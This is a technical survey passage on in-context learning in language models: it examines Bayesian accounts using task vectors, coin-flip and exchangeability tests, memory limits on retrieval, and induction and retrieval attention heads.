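Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20 examples of one of 12 word tasks, such as translation into French, antonyms or past tenses. In a comparison of five tasks, the task with the largest weight was the right one no more often than chance after one example, but at least 97% of the time after four.

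This is a slower start than Bayes' rule would suggest if those five tasks were the only options, since "dog: chien" is clearly not an antonym or a past tense. But they are only a few of the many possibilities for a language model, and vectors calculated from prompts with 20 examples may poorly describe its state after one example.

The models also received unnatural tasks, such as repeating a word ("run: runrun") or spelling the answer backwards. On these tasks, their activations stayed mostly outside the space spanned by the 12 task vectors. This resembles the result for new dice, but a familiar task left out of the 12 might also fall outside that space. Gemma-3-4B was an exception. It showed no clear separation between natural and unnatural tasks, but its typical accuracy on the natural ones was the highest of all the models, so good performance evidently doesn't require a clear separation.

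Another test used personas, following a study by Bigelow and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read up to 128 first-person statements typical of one persona, followed by "Another statement about myself:". The three personas were psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. For contexts of psychopathy statements, the weight on psychopathy rose as follows:

| Statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
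|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The starting value is 1/3 by construction, because the prompts for all three personas are identical when they contain no statements. Yan and colleagues calculated the task vectors from other contexts of 128 statements, so a final weight near 1 at that length mainly shows that different statements by the same persona lead to similar activations.

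In between, the weight rises more slowly than a posterior over three personas should. If each statement were twice as likely under the right persona as under either of the others, Bayes' rule would give 89% after four statements and near certainty after sixteen. When the contexts mixed psychopathy and science statements, the weight rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathy statements, whereas a posterior over fixed personas would switch sharply around one half. The weight may be closer to a running average of the statements, or to an estimate for a speaker who combines several traits.

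Yan and colleagues call the persona result qualitative because no exact posterior is available. They describe all their evidence from pretrained models as observational, since they measured the weights in these models but did not change them. Transplant experiments show that task vectors can affect a language model's answers, but they don't show that the weights are posterior probabilities.

### Biased coins

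Coin flips allow a more direct comparison with Bayesian updating, because we can calculate how any given prior should change. Gupta and colleagues mainly object that models discount earlier flips too quickly. In the rule that best fitted the models' forecasts, each new flip multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a factor γ, then adds 1 to the count for the result. Plain Bayesian updating has γ = 1, while the fitted values for eight models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

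Under this rule, the counts add up to 1/(1 − γ) in the long run, so the models used the equivalent of only 1.4 to 11 flips. For the model with γ = 0.31, the latest flip alone accounts for 69% of the forecast. Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, which fits the model with γ = 0.91 but not this one.

They reply that most of the departure from the true posterior comes from poor priors, and that the updates are broadly Bayesian over a shorter horizon. The switch in their coin's bias can justify some forgetting, but even a forecaster who expected a change about once in fifty flips would remember far more than two flips. Fitting both the prior and γ to the model also makes the rule flexible enough to match many forecasters that simply follow recent results.

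Rapid forgetting could also produce the overconfidence that Samanta and colleagues found in larger models, even when the coin's bias stayed the same. With γ = 0.5, four heads in a row raise the forecast for heads to at least 0.94, and such runs are common even with a fair coin.

Larger models were not clearly better in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. Across a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, the largest usually ended further from the right distribution than the smaller ones. Three coin flips were enough to noticeably improve the predictions of the models they tested, but even a hundred didn't bring them fully to the correct bias. These results support a loose Bayesian account, in which examples move predictions in the right direction, but not the precise accumulation of evidence that small transformers can learn.

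### Hidden bracket strings

Short summaries can also fail in small networks trained on a known source. Yan and colleagues took a balanced string of 20 brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, and scattered the brackets among random digits, keeping their order. There are 16,796 such strings, and the task variable is which of them is used.

A fixed window of recent tokens isn't enough to determine how many brackets are still open. By contrast, Markov chains whose next symbol depends on the last ten symbols still fitted the account once the analysis used all ten, which reduced the unexplained variation from 90% to 8%.

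For the bracket sequences, the obvious summary is the number of brackets still open, but this left 58 to 84% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The whole prefix left only 2 to 4% unexplained. After seven brackets there are 35 possible prefixes, and a probe identified the right one 98.6% of the time. The network evidently kept the whole prefix, and its activations didn't settle into the form that defines task vectors.

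Yan and colleagues conclude that this source of balanced bracket strings has no compact sufficient statistic. That is true for identifying the string, but predicting the next bracket may need much less information. Six brackets can form five balanced strings: `((()))`, `(()())`, `(())()`, `()(())` and `()()()`. If they are equally likely, the beginning `(()` leaves the second and third possible, while `()(` leaves the fourth and fifth. The two posteriors share no strings, but in both cases the next bracket is equally likely to open or close.

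More generally, when all balanced strings are equally likely, the number of brackets so far and the number still open determine the forecast. The network seems to have kept more information than it needed, which fits Ortega and colleagues' warning that training doesn't force a network to find the smallest summary. If the training set contained only some of the strings, the exact sequence of brackets so far would also help with prediction.

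### Forcing a model to use a task variable

If in-context learning works by inferring the task, a network that has to infer it might generalise better. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* with a model made of two networks. A transformer compressed the examples into a short vector, and a second network predicted the answer from that vector and the new input. They compared this model with an ordinary transformer of similar size, in which the new input could attend directly to every example.

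They compared the designs on regression, classification, visual puzzles from intelligence tests, a game of combining stones and potions, and data on the effects of switching off genes. On test data like the training data, both did well, and the ordinary transformer was usually slightly better. The split design also brought no general gain on inputs spread three times as widely or on new combinations of familiar task components. In regression, both designs failed badly on the wider inputs, and the ordinary one deteriorated slightly less.

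A linear probe could usually recover the true task variable from the short vector, and adding a training signal for that variable barely helped. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the true prediction function, such as multiplying the inputs by the inferred regression weights, the model could then solve most of the tested tasks outside the training range. Nonlinear regression was the exception, probably because its task variable, all the weights of a small neural network, was too hard to infer. So in most cases the original model had inferred the task variable but had not learned to use it reliably.

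The Bayesian account predicts that inferring the task explicitly will bring no advantage on test data like the training data, because models with and without explicit inference can approach the same posterior predictive. On other data, the training loss doesn't determine how either kind of model should behave. The apparent lack of advantage, raised as an objection to this account, is therefore consistent with it. It does count against the stronger claim that a network will generalise well once it has identified the task.

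Another finding is harder to reconcile with task vectors. Mittal and colleagues could make the split network answer as if the task were different by altering the short vector, but they found no activations in the ordinary transformer that they could alter to the same effect. Yan and colleagues were able to change the task this way in ordinary transformers, but with three recurring tasks. In their regression networks, the directions needed for new tasks mostly encoded the predicted output for the current input and almost nothing about the regression weights.

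An ordinary transformer may therefore never build a separate description of a new task. Mittal and colleagues describe an alternative that suits attention well, in which the network compares the new input with each example and gives the most similar examples the most influence on its answer.

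## Exchangeable examples and the tests based on their order

The eight word pairs in the translation prompt could come in any order without changing the task. A Bayesian learner that knows this should give "fenêtre" the same probability after every arrangement, whatever its prior. We can therefore test whether a language model behaves like such a learner by reordering the pairs, without knowing the model's prior.

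### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability is the same in every order. In the two-coin game, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads each have probability 0.08. If someone may swap the coins between flips, heads-heads-tails has probability 0.096 and heads-tails-heads has 0.082, so the sequence is no longer exchangeable. Ye and Namkoong (2024) point out in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* that in text we can reorder whole examples or documents, but not tokens. For example, we can shuffle the translation pairs, but not the letters within them.

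Flips of a coin with an unknown but fixed bias are always exchangeable, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, there is a task variable θ that makes the observations independent draws from the same distribution once θ is known:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ,

where π is the prior. For coin flips, θ is the long-run share of heads. We saw earlier that the same distribution over sequences can usually be written as a mixture in many ways. Only one of these mixtures has independent draws, so exchangeability removes much of that freedom.

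An exchangeable sequence is guaranteed to be a mixture of independent, identically distributed draws only if it is infinite. Suppose we draw two balls, without replacement, from a bag with one red and one black ball. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but no such mixture could rule out getting the same colour twice.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the theorem applies to a transformer only if the product of the model's own forecasts defines an exchangeable distribution. Training on exchangeable data encourages this but doesn't guarantee it.

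### Counts and the martingale property

The earlier coin forecasts depended only on the counts because the flips are exchangeable. The forecast for heads is the probability of the flips so far followed by a head, divided by the probability of the flips so far, and reordering those flips changes neither probability.

Exchangeability also restricts what happens when a model continues the sequence itself. Swapping the next two flips leaves the probability unchanged, so for any context of n flips,

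P(flip n+2 is heads | context) = P(flip n+1 is heads | context).

The left side is the average forecast for flip n+2 over the possible outcomes of flip n+1. The forecast must therefore stay the same on average after the model generates another flip, which is the martingale property. After heads, heads, tails, the two-coin forecast is 0.68. Another head would raise it to 0.765 and a tail would lower it to 0.5, so the average forecast is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5, which is again 0.68.

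The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. An example is the forgetful rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to language models, with γ = 0.5 and starting counts of one head and one tail. Its predicted probability of heads is 0.44 after heads, heads, tails but 0.81 after tails, heads, heads, so order matters. Yet the rule still has the martingale property. From 0.44, the prediction moves to 0.72 after a head or 0.22 after a tail, and these average to 0.44 when weighted by the predicted probability of each outcome. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) explains that the property guarantees exchangeability only in the limit, far into the continuation. The forgetful rule's continuations eventually become all heads or all tails, so from then on their order doesn't matter.

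### Exchangeability and fixed dimension

Exchangeability is about order, and fixed dimension is about how much a forecaster must remember. A source can have either without the other:

| Source | Exchangeable? | Summary needed for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Coin with unknown bias | Yes | Fixed: two counts |
| List of people's home cities | Yes | Grows with each new person |
| Two coins with swaps, known probabilities | No | Fixed: one belief |
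| Story in which people keep moving | No | Grows: everyone's latest city |

In the story, Ann ends up in Cairo if "Ann moved to Lima" comes before "Ann moved to Cairo", and in Lima if the order is reversed. A model that looked up every city in the list perfectly would pass any test based on order, so these tests can't distinguish a model that uses a short summary from one that uses retrieval.

### Martingale tests of language models

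Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave language models a set of observations, let them generate more, and checked whether the generated values drifted. The prompts described the type of distribution and stated that the observations were independent. There were three kinds of artificial data:

- coin flips with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
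- text records of patients, half of whom have a symptom, with a disease in 70% of those who have the symptom and 30% of the others

They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. One statistic was the average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half. For the bell curve, they also compared the averages of the squares, which can reveal a change in spread. A second statistic compared how each generated value was related to the next one with how it was related to a later one. Both statistics should be close to zero if the martingale property holds.

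To find out how close, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian forecaster 300 times. The choice of prior hardly mattered. After 50 flips, replacing a uniform prior with one that strongly favoured tails moved the limits by only about 0.0001.

With 50 observed flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coin biases. With 100 generated flips, departures were more common. Results were worse on the other data, even for short continuations. After 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted within the next 50, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian forecasts in further tests. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell outside the range.

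A third statistic measured uncertainty about θ, which a single forecast can't reveal. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands the same way, but we don't know which way. The forecast for the first flip is 0.5 for both, but in longer continuations the fair coin gives a mixture of heads and tails, while the other gives all heads or all tails. Falck and colleagues therefore estimated θ from each continuation and measured how much the estimates varied. This variation should shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observed flips, n, grows. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

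Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are the weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The drift on short runs of numbers is harder to explain by accumulated errors.

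Even so, a failure rules out only Bayesian inference that treats the data as exchangeable. For the two coins with swaps, the correct forecast after one head is 0.644 for the next flip and 0.615 for the one after that, so an ideal Bayesian would fail this test. The models had been told that the observations were independent, but they may not have fully used that information. (A Bayesian's belief about a *fixed* claim must have the martingale property for any source. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this version to language-model reasoning, by checking whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which it later changes.)

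### Later tests

Falck and colleagues tested models from 2020 to 2023. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their own earlier answers. In their main example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. The coin-flip results showed the opposite pattern, with better agreement on short continuations. One possible reason is that the multiple-choice prompts began without any answers, whereas the coin-flip prompts contained at least 20 observations.

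Adding five separately drawn answers to the prompt reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning that penalised differences between early and late forecasts. But a stable forecast isn't necessarily a good one. On a test of common sense, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when the answer came from a long continuation without the added answers. Adding the five answers brought it back to 78%. A forecaster that repeated one of its earlier answers at random would also have the martingale property, without inferring anything about the question.

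Networks trained for Bayesian prediction do better but aren't perfect. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports that prior-fitted networks' forecasts narrowed slightly over the first few generated values and then stayed stable.

### Averaging over orders

A transformer's positional encodings let it distinguish between orders of the examples that a Bayesian would treat alike. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that a transformer should be judged by its forecast averaged over all orders. In their revised version, they accept that a transformer sensitive to order isn't performing exact Bayesian inference, but defend the claim that this sensitivity adds little log loss.

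The expected extra loss for a random order of the examples is the extra loss of the order-averaged forecast plus the loss added by using one order instead of the average. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.6 and a model gives 0.5 after half of the orders and 0.7 after the other half. The averaged forecast is correct, but using a single order adds 0.03 bits of loss on average. Averaging over orders never increases the expected loss, whether or not the forecaster is Bayesian.

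After 256 flips, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits more per forecast than the Bayesian reference, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011 bits more. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the forecasts over different orders of the same flips, the differences fell to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits, so almost all of the excess came from order. The 7B model also seems to use the counts. Copying a few directions of its activations from a prompt with different counts moved its forecast 85 to 88% of the way to the forecast for that prompt.

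A forecaster that ignores all but the latest flips could also produce these results. By the earlier rule, not knowing the bias adds about 0.72/n bits of loss, so a forecaster that used only the latest 32 of the 256 flips would lose about 0.020 bits more than one that used them all. If we averaged its forecasts over every order of the flips, each flip would be among the latest 32 equally often, and the average would be almost exactly Bayesian. An extreme example is a forecaster that always predicts a repeat of the latest flip. Over the three orders of two heads and a tail, its forecast probabilities of heads are 0, 1 and 1. Each of these is absurd, but they average to 2/3, which is a sensible forecast.

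Chlon and colleagues also give a bound on the effect of order. It assumes that order affects the forecast only through the sum of the position codes of the heads, divided by the number of flips, t. The standard deviation of the expected log loss across orders is then at most

Lσ / (2√(t − 1)),

where σ measures how much the position codes differ and L is the forecast's sensitivity to that quantity. With L and σ fixed, going from 17 flips to 65 halves the bound. But each flip contributes only 1/t of the total, so a forecaster that mostly follows the latest flip needs an L that grows with t, and its bound need not shrink. The revised paper presents the formula as an illustration, not as a theorem about transformers.

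To test whether position codes cause the sensitivity to order, they trained small transformers on coin flips with four kinds of position code and with none. The variance of the forecast across orders was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with codes, and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, without them. The result without codes follows from the design, because nothing else in these networks could reveal the order. Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each position use only earlier ones. With several layers, the mask can reveal the order even without position codes.

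The forecasts of the networks with position codes hardly depended on order, whereas the variance of Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts across orderings was about 0.005 after 16 observations, thousands of times larger. So position codes allow a model to use order, but training determines how much it does. Using order helps a model trained on text, where order usually matters. Restarting the position codes at each example cut Qwen's variance by a factor of 21 but slightly increased its loss.

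Averaging over orders doesn't remove the earlier objection. Falck and colleagues reshuffled the observations for each continuation in their martingale tests, so their statistics already average over prompt orders, and they still found failures. The claim about loss remains useful, but it is weaker than the claim that a model performs Bayesian inference on the prompt it receives.

Sensitivity to order can do little harm in practice. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions with eight worked examples each, averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. However, examples that all illustrate one task are a favourable case, and reordering the evidence in question answering may have a different effect.

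### Models built to be exchangeable

Ye and Namkoong also designed a transformer that ignores the order of its examples. They removed the position codes, combined each input and its output into one token, and changed the attention mask so that every prediction uses only the earlier examples and the new input. They compared this network with versions of GPT-2 on linear regression. Some versions were trained on shuffled examples, and others with a penalty for differences between their one-step and two-step forecasts.

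The new design did best, with 0.2 million weights against GPT-2's 9 million. After training on sequences of only eight examples, it predicted well on much longer ones, where the ordinary GPT-2 did poorly. Removing GPT-2's positional encodings helped, but not as much as the new design did.

Its continuations also gave better estimates of the posterior over the regression weights. With one weight, the KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.083 after training on sequences of eight examples and 0.025 after training on sequences of 32. With eight weights, the divergences were 6.2 and 0.50, so the design didn't remove the need for longer training sequences when θ had more dimensions. The theoretical guarantee for long sequences also assumes that θ has a fixed dimension. Under that assumption, the extra loss per observation, compared with the best fixed θ, falls roughly in proportion to (log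 T)/T for sequences of length T.

But the design doesn't guarantee exchangeability, as Mittal, Li and colleagues later showed in a correction that Namkoong co-authored. It ensures only that reordering past examples leaves the next forecast unchanged. Consider a forecaster that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip and 0.9 on the second, whatever the first result was. It ignores the order of past flips, yet it gives heads then tails a probability of 0.05 and tails then heads 0.45. It also lacks the martingale property, because its forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.9 without any evidence.

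Mittal, Li and colleagues found in their own experiments on artificial data that such masks required more computation and gave worse predictions than an ordinary causal mask. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from removing the position codes or combining inputs with outputs, rather than from the mask.

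## Retrieval from the context, the memory it needs and the attention heads that do it

Tests based on order can't distinguish a short summary from a perfect lookup, but the two differ in how much they have to store. Someone forecasting coin flips needs only the counts of heads and tails, while a reader who may be asked about any of six people has to remember each person's city.

### What counts as retrieval

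A prediction requires retrieval if it depends on only a few earlier tokens and nothing reveals which ones until the question appears. Agarwal and colleagues say that recall differs from their other tasks because the question comes only after those tokens.

The passage about Ann meets both conditions, because a reader cannot tell which of the six sentences matters until the question in the last line. If the question came first, the reader could ignore five of the sentences and remember one city.

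A prediction can depend on a few tokens without requiring retrieval. If someone may swap the coin for another between flips, for example, the latest few flips largely determine the forecast. But a forecaster knows in advance that the latest flips will matter most, so they can update a single belief after each flip and forget the flip itself.

In associative recall, a list such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" comes before a cue such as "B", and the correct answer is 3. The task is pure retrieval because the pairs are random and the cue can be the letter from any pair.

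Copying is a borderline case because each token of the copy depends on one earlier token, but the tokens are needed in a predictable order if the copy always starts from the beginning. It still takes as much memory as a lookup, since every token will eventually be needed. In ordinary text, a repeated name or quotation can resume an earlier passage at any point, so the order is no longer predictable and both conditions hold.

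A few-shot prompt can allow retrieval without requiring it. Suppose the translation prompt ends with "dog:" instead of "window:". The answer, "chien", is in the first line, but a model that has recognised the task can also get it from its weights. To find out which it does, we could replace "chien" in the first line with "cheval", the French for "horse". A model that looks up the pair will then answer "cheval", and one that translates will answer "chien".

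Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, ran a test of this type with general-knowledge questions and supporting documents, replacing the answer in each document with a different one. A small transformer gave the replacement 16.4% of the time when the prompt contained the original question, but 73.8% of the time when the prompt ended with the four words just before the answer in the document. The other cases weren't all answers from the weights, since a model of this size gets many such questions wrong. So whether a model retrieves can depend on how closely the prompt matches the text it has to find.

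### How many bits a lookup needs

Suppose a text gives the home cities of n people in a fixed order, and each person is equally likely to live in any of V cities. A model reads the text and keeps only a state of b bits. Then someone asks where one of the people lives.

There are Vⁿ possible texts but at most 2ᵇ states. If 2ᵇ is smaller than Vⁿ, at least two texts lead to the same state. Those texts disagree about at least one person, yet the model must respond to both in the same way, so it can't always be right about that person. Answering every question correctly therefore requires 2ᵇ ≥ Vⁿ, or

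n ≤ b / log₂ V.

In the earlier example with 256 cities, a state of 8,000 bits can therefore cover at most 1,000 people.

Allowing a few mistakes hardly changes this. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, uses two standard results from information theory. The data processing inequality implies that answers computed from the state can't contain more information about the text than the state does, which is at most b bits. By Fano's inequality, an answer that is wrong with probability ε must carry at least

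log₂ V − h(ε) − ε log₂(V − 1)

bits about its fact, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin with bias ε. For 256 cities and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 7.84 bits instead of 8, so the limit rises only from 1,000 people to 1,020.

The chance of getting every token right falls much faster. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a model with a b-bit state copies a random string of n tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of size V, perfectly with probability at most 2ᵇ/Vⁿ. If the state is ten bits smaller than the string requires, this probability is less than one in a thousand.

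These bounds don't depend on the number of weights or the time spent on each token. The derivation above therefore shows that constant memory alone rules out recall that grows with the text, although Zhou presents the result as a conflict between three goals: constant computation per token, constant memory, and growing recall.

This memory requirement assumes that the facts are independent and that the question comes last. A list in which most people live in the same city takes fewer bits, and a model given the question first would need to keep only 8 bits for the answer.

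Attention avoids the limit because its memory grows with the context. It stores a key and a value for every token, which lets any later position search the context by content. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the keys and values for 100,000 tokens take up more than 50 gigabytes in Llama 2 7B. The tokens themselves, at 15 bits each for a vocabulary of 32,000, would fit in 0.2 megabytes.

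### Recall and copying in trained networks

In the associative recall task, each sequence lists 16 pairs, drawn from 256 possible cues and 256 possible targets, and then gives three of the cues. Agarwal and colleagues trained networks with 570,000 to 660,000 weights on 50,000 sequences for 30 passes. The transformer reached 100% accuracy by the twelfth pass. Mamba reached 97.8% after all 30, and the LSTM reached 0.5%, about the same as guessing.

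The memory bound can't explain the LSTM's failure. Sixteen targets take 16 × 8 = 128 bits, and remembering the cues takes at most another 128. The network used vectors of 128 numbers, which at 32 bits each could hold 4,096 bits. So the LSTM had room for the list but didn't learn to store it and look things up in it. (The paper's results mention 64 pairs, and its sequence length of 137 tokens suits 64 better than 16. Even 64 pairs would need at most 1,024 bits.)

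Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Mamba can't do this type of lookup, which seems too strong for a network with 97.8% accuracy. Mamba did learn more slowly, and Jelassi and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained models to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best model with a fixed-size state. An LSTM learned to copy shorter strings but not strings of that length. A string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits, so capacity is again an unlikely explanation.

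Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by taking the last few letters it has written, finding them in the original and writing the letter that follows. This method fails only if the same run of letters occurs twice. In 300 random letters, the probability that some run of five occurs twice is below 300²/26⁵, or 0.8%. Trained transformers seem to use a similar method, since they failed to copy strings in which a long enough run appeared twice.

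The method doesn't depend on the length of the string. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, the transformers lost accuracy gradually as the strings got longer, while the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately.

Pretrained language models showed the same difference when Jelassi and colleagues gave them a phone book and asked for one person's number. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models had a lower loss on ordinary text. Average loss is therefore a poor guide to how well a model retrieves.

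### Memory that ordinary training leaves unused

Linear attention removes the softmax and adds the outer product of each key and its value to a single matrix of fixed size. Multiplying this matrix by a query gives the sum of all stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query.

Suppose Ann's key is (1, 0), Tom's is (0, 1) and Ruth's is (0.6, 0.8). The query (1, 0) should return Ann's city, Lima, but it returns Lima plus 0.6 times Ruth's city, Perth, because Ruth's key overlaps with Ann's. A query ten times as long would only multiply both parts by ten. With softmax attention, the longer query gives scores of 10, 0 and 6, and Lima gets 98% of the weight.

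More dimensions leave room for many keys that barely overlap. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found that Mamba learns to assign such keys when trained on associative recall. The small overlaps partly cancel, so the total interference from n facts grows only as √n. The state size therefore needs to grow in proportion to n log V, as in the memory bound.

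In practice, networks need much more memory than the minimum. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested several kinds of linear attention with a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, half of them targets. A network could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state. A pair takes at most 24 bits, 12 for the target and up to 12 for its cue, while 32 numbers take 512 bits even at 16 bits each. When they quadrupled the vocabulary, a network needed 36 numbers per pair, close to the 15% increase expected if memory grows in proportion to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Changing the number of weights while keeping the state the same size made little difference.

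This rule implies that one layer of an ordinary-sized language model could hold thousands of facts. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this by training single layers on 4,096 pairs. Plain linear attention recalled 3,018 of them. DeltaNet, which corrects what the table already holds for a key before it writes a new value, recalled 3,442.

Ordinary language-model training didn't teach DeltaNet to retrieve a long passage from its context. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million weights on 15 billion tokens of web text, then had them predict the second copy of a repeated passage. For passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. DeltaNet could predict about half of the tokens without having seen the passage, so the first copy hardly helped it.

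After extra training on copying, with no change in the size of its state, DeltaNet got 99.8% right on passages of 4,096 tokens. So the original model had enough memory but hadn't learned to use it for this. The extra training also reduced DeltaNet's accuracy on unseen text from 49.4% to 22.4%.

One likely reason is that exact lookup rarely helps predict ordinary text. Only 1.7% of the tokens in a held-out sample completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. On those tokens, the linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's. On the other tokens, the difference was between −0.02 and 0.04 nats.

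A milder treatment worked better than pure copying. For the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences later in the same context and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helped to predict. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the model matched an ordinarily trained transformer on rare pairs repeated over long distances. The loss on general text rose slightly.

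Keeping every token doesn't guarantee retrieval either. The transformer's copying accuracy fell to 33% on passages of 4,096 tokens, because the passage and its copy together were longer than any training context. After the extra training on copying, it copied perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, but its accuracy was only 3% at 8,192. DeltaNet's accuracy was still 62% at 16,384.

### Hybrid models

Several recent language models use softmax attention in some layers and keep a fixed-size state in others. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what each part contributes. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a context, erased either the attention memory or the fixed-size state, and then asked a question.

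When the models could use only the attention memory, they kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up a value in a small dictionary or an item in a list. Their accuracy was zero when they could use only the fixed-size state, even for very short lists, so the state's limited size alone doesn't explain the failure.

The pattern reversed when the models were told to answer in a certain language. With only the fixed-size state, they followed the instruction 70 to 80% as often as normal, compared with about 1% with only the attention memory. Imitating a persona also depended mainly on the state. A language or a persona is much like a small task variable, while a dictionary is a list of independent facts. The state seems to have specialised roughly in the first kind of information, and the attention memory in the second.

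After a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the fixed-size state often wrongly answered that "sleep" had been on it. They also tended to accept "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state evidently preserved the general meaning and parts of the words, but not which words had occurred.

Erasing half of a model's memory could cause failures simply because this never happens in training. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention memory from one context with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second.

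Each memory may still hold more than one type of information. With only the attention memory, the models could name the language they were supposed to use, but they still answered in English. The fixed-state layers may also take part in retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studies hybrids that retrieve well and concludes that the fixed-state layers build the query that the attention layers use for the lookup.

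### How an induction head works

Researchers have traced some lookups to individual attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a pair of heads in different layers that continues a repeated pattern. After "Ann Lima Tom Oslo Ann", for instance, the next token should be "Lima".

The first head adds information about the preceding token to each position:

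| Position | Token | Information added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | none |
| 2 | Lima | follows "Ann" |
| 3 | Tom | follows "Lima" |
| 4 | Oslo | follows "Tom" |
| 5 | Ann | follows "Oslo" |

The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. Its query at position 5 matches keys at positions that follow "Ann". The keys contain the information that the first head added, so the best match is position 2. The value there encodes "Lima", and the head's output makes "Lima" more likely as the next token.

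A single layer can't do this, because the key at position 2 would contain only "Lima", and nothing would link it to "Ann". Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only networks, but not in one-layer ones.

Researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. Because the tokens are random, the head can't be relying on word pairs memorised in training.

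This literal matching isn't enough for the question about Ann, because the prompt ends with a question mark and has no earlier one to match. If the prompt ended with "Ann lives in", matching only "in" would find all six sentences, so the model would also need to match the name. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads in large models match by meaning instead of exact tokens, and they found heads that did both kinds of matching.

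"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. Its main evidence is that these heads form early in training, at the same time as models suddenly get better at using context. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time also shifted the improvement. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, and the paper describes its case as preliminary and indirect.

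They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. A model can do well on this measure by predicting repeated names and phrases, without learning any task from examples.

### Retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues looked for the attention heads that find facts in long texts. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to answer a question about a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. One hidden sentence described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco.

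They scored each head while the model wrote its answer. A head's score is the share of tokens in the hidden sentence that received its largest attention weight as the model wrote that same token. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. Only 3 to 6% of heads qualified, in models from four families.

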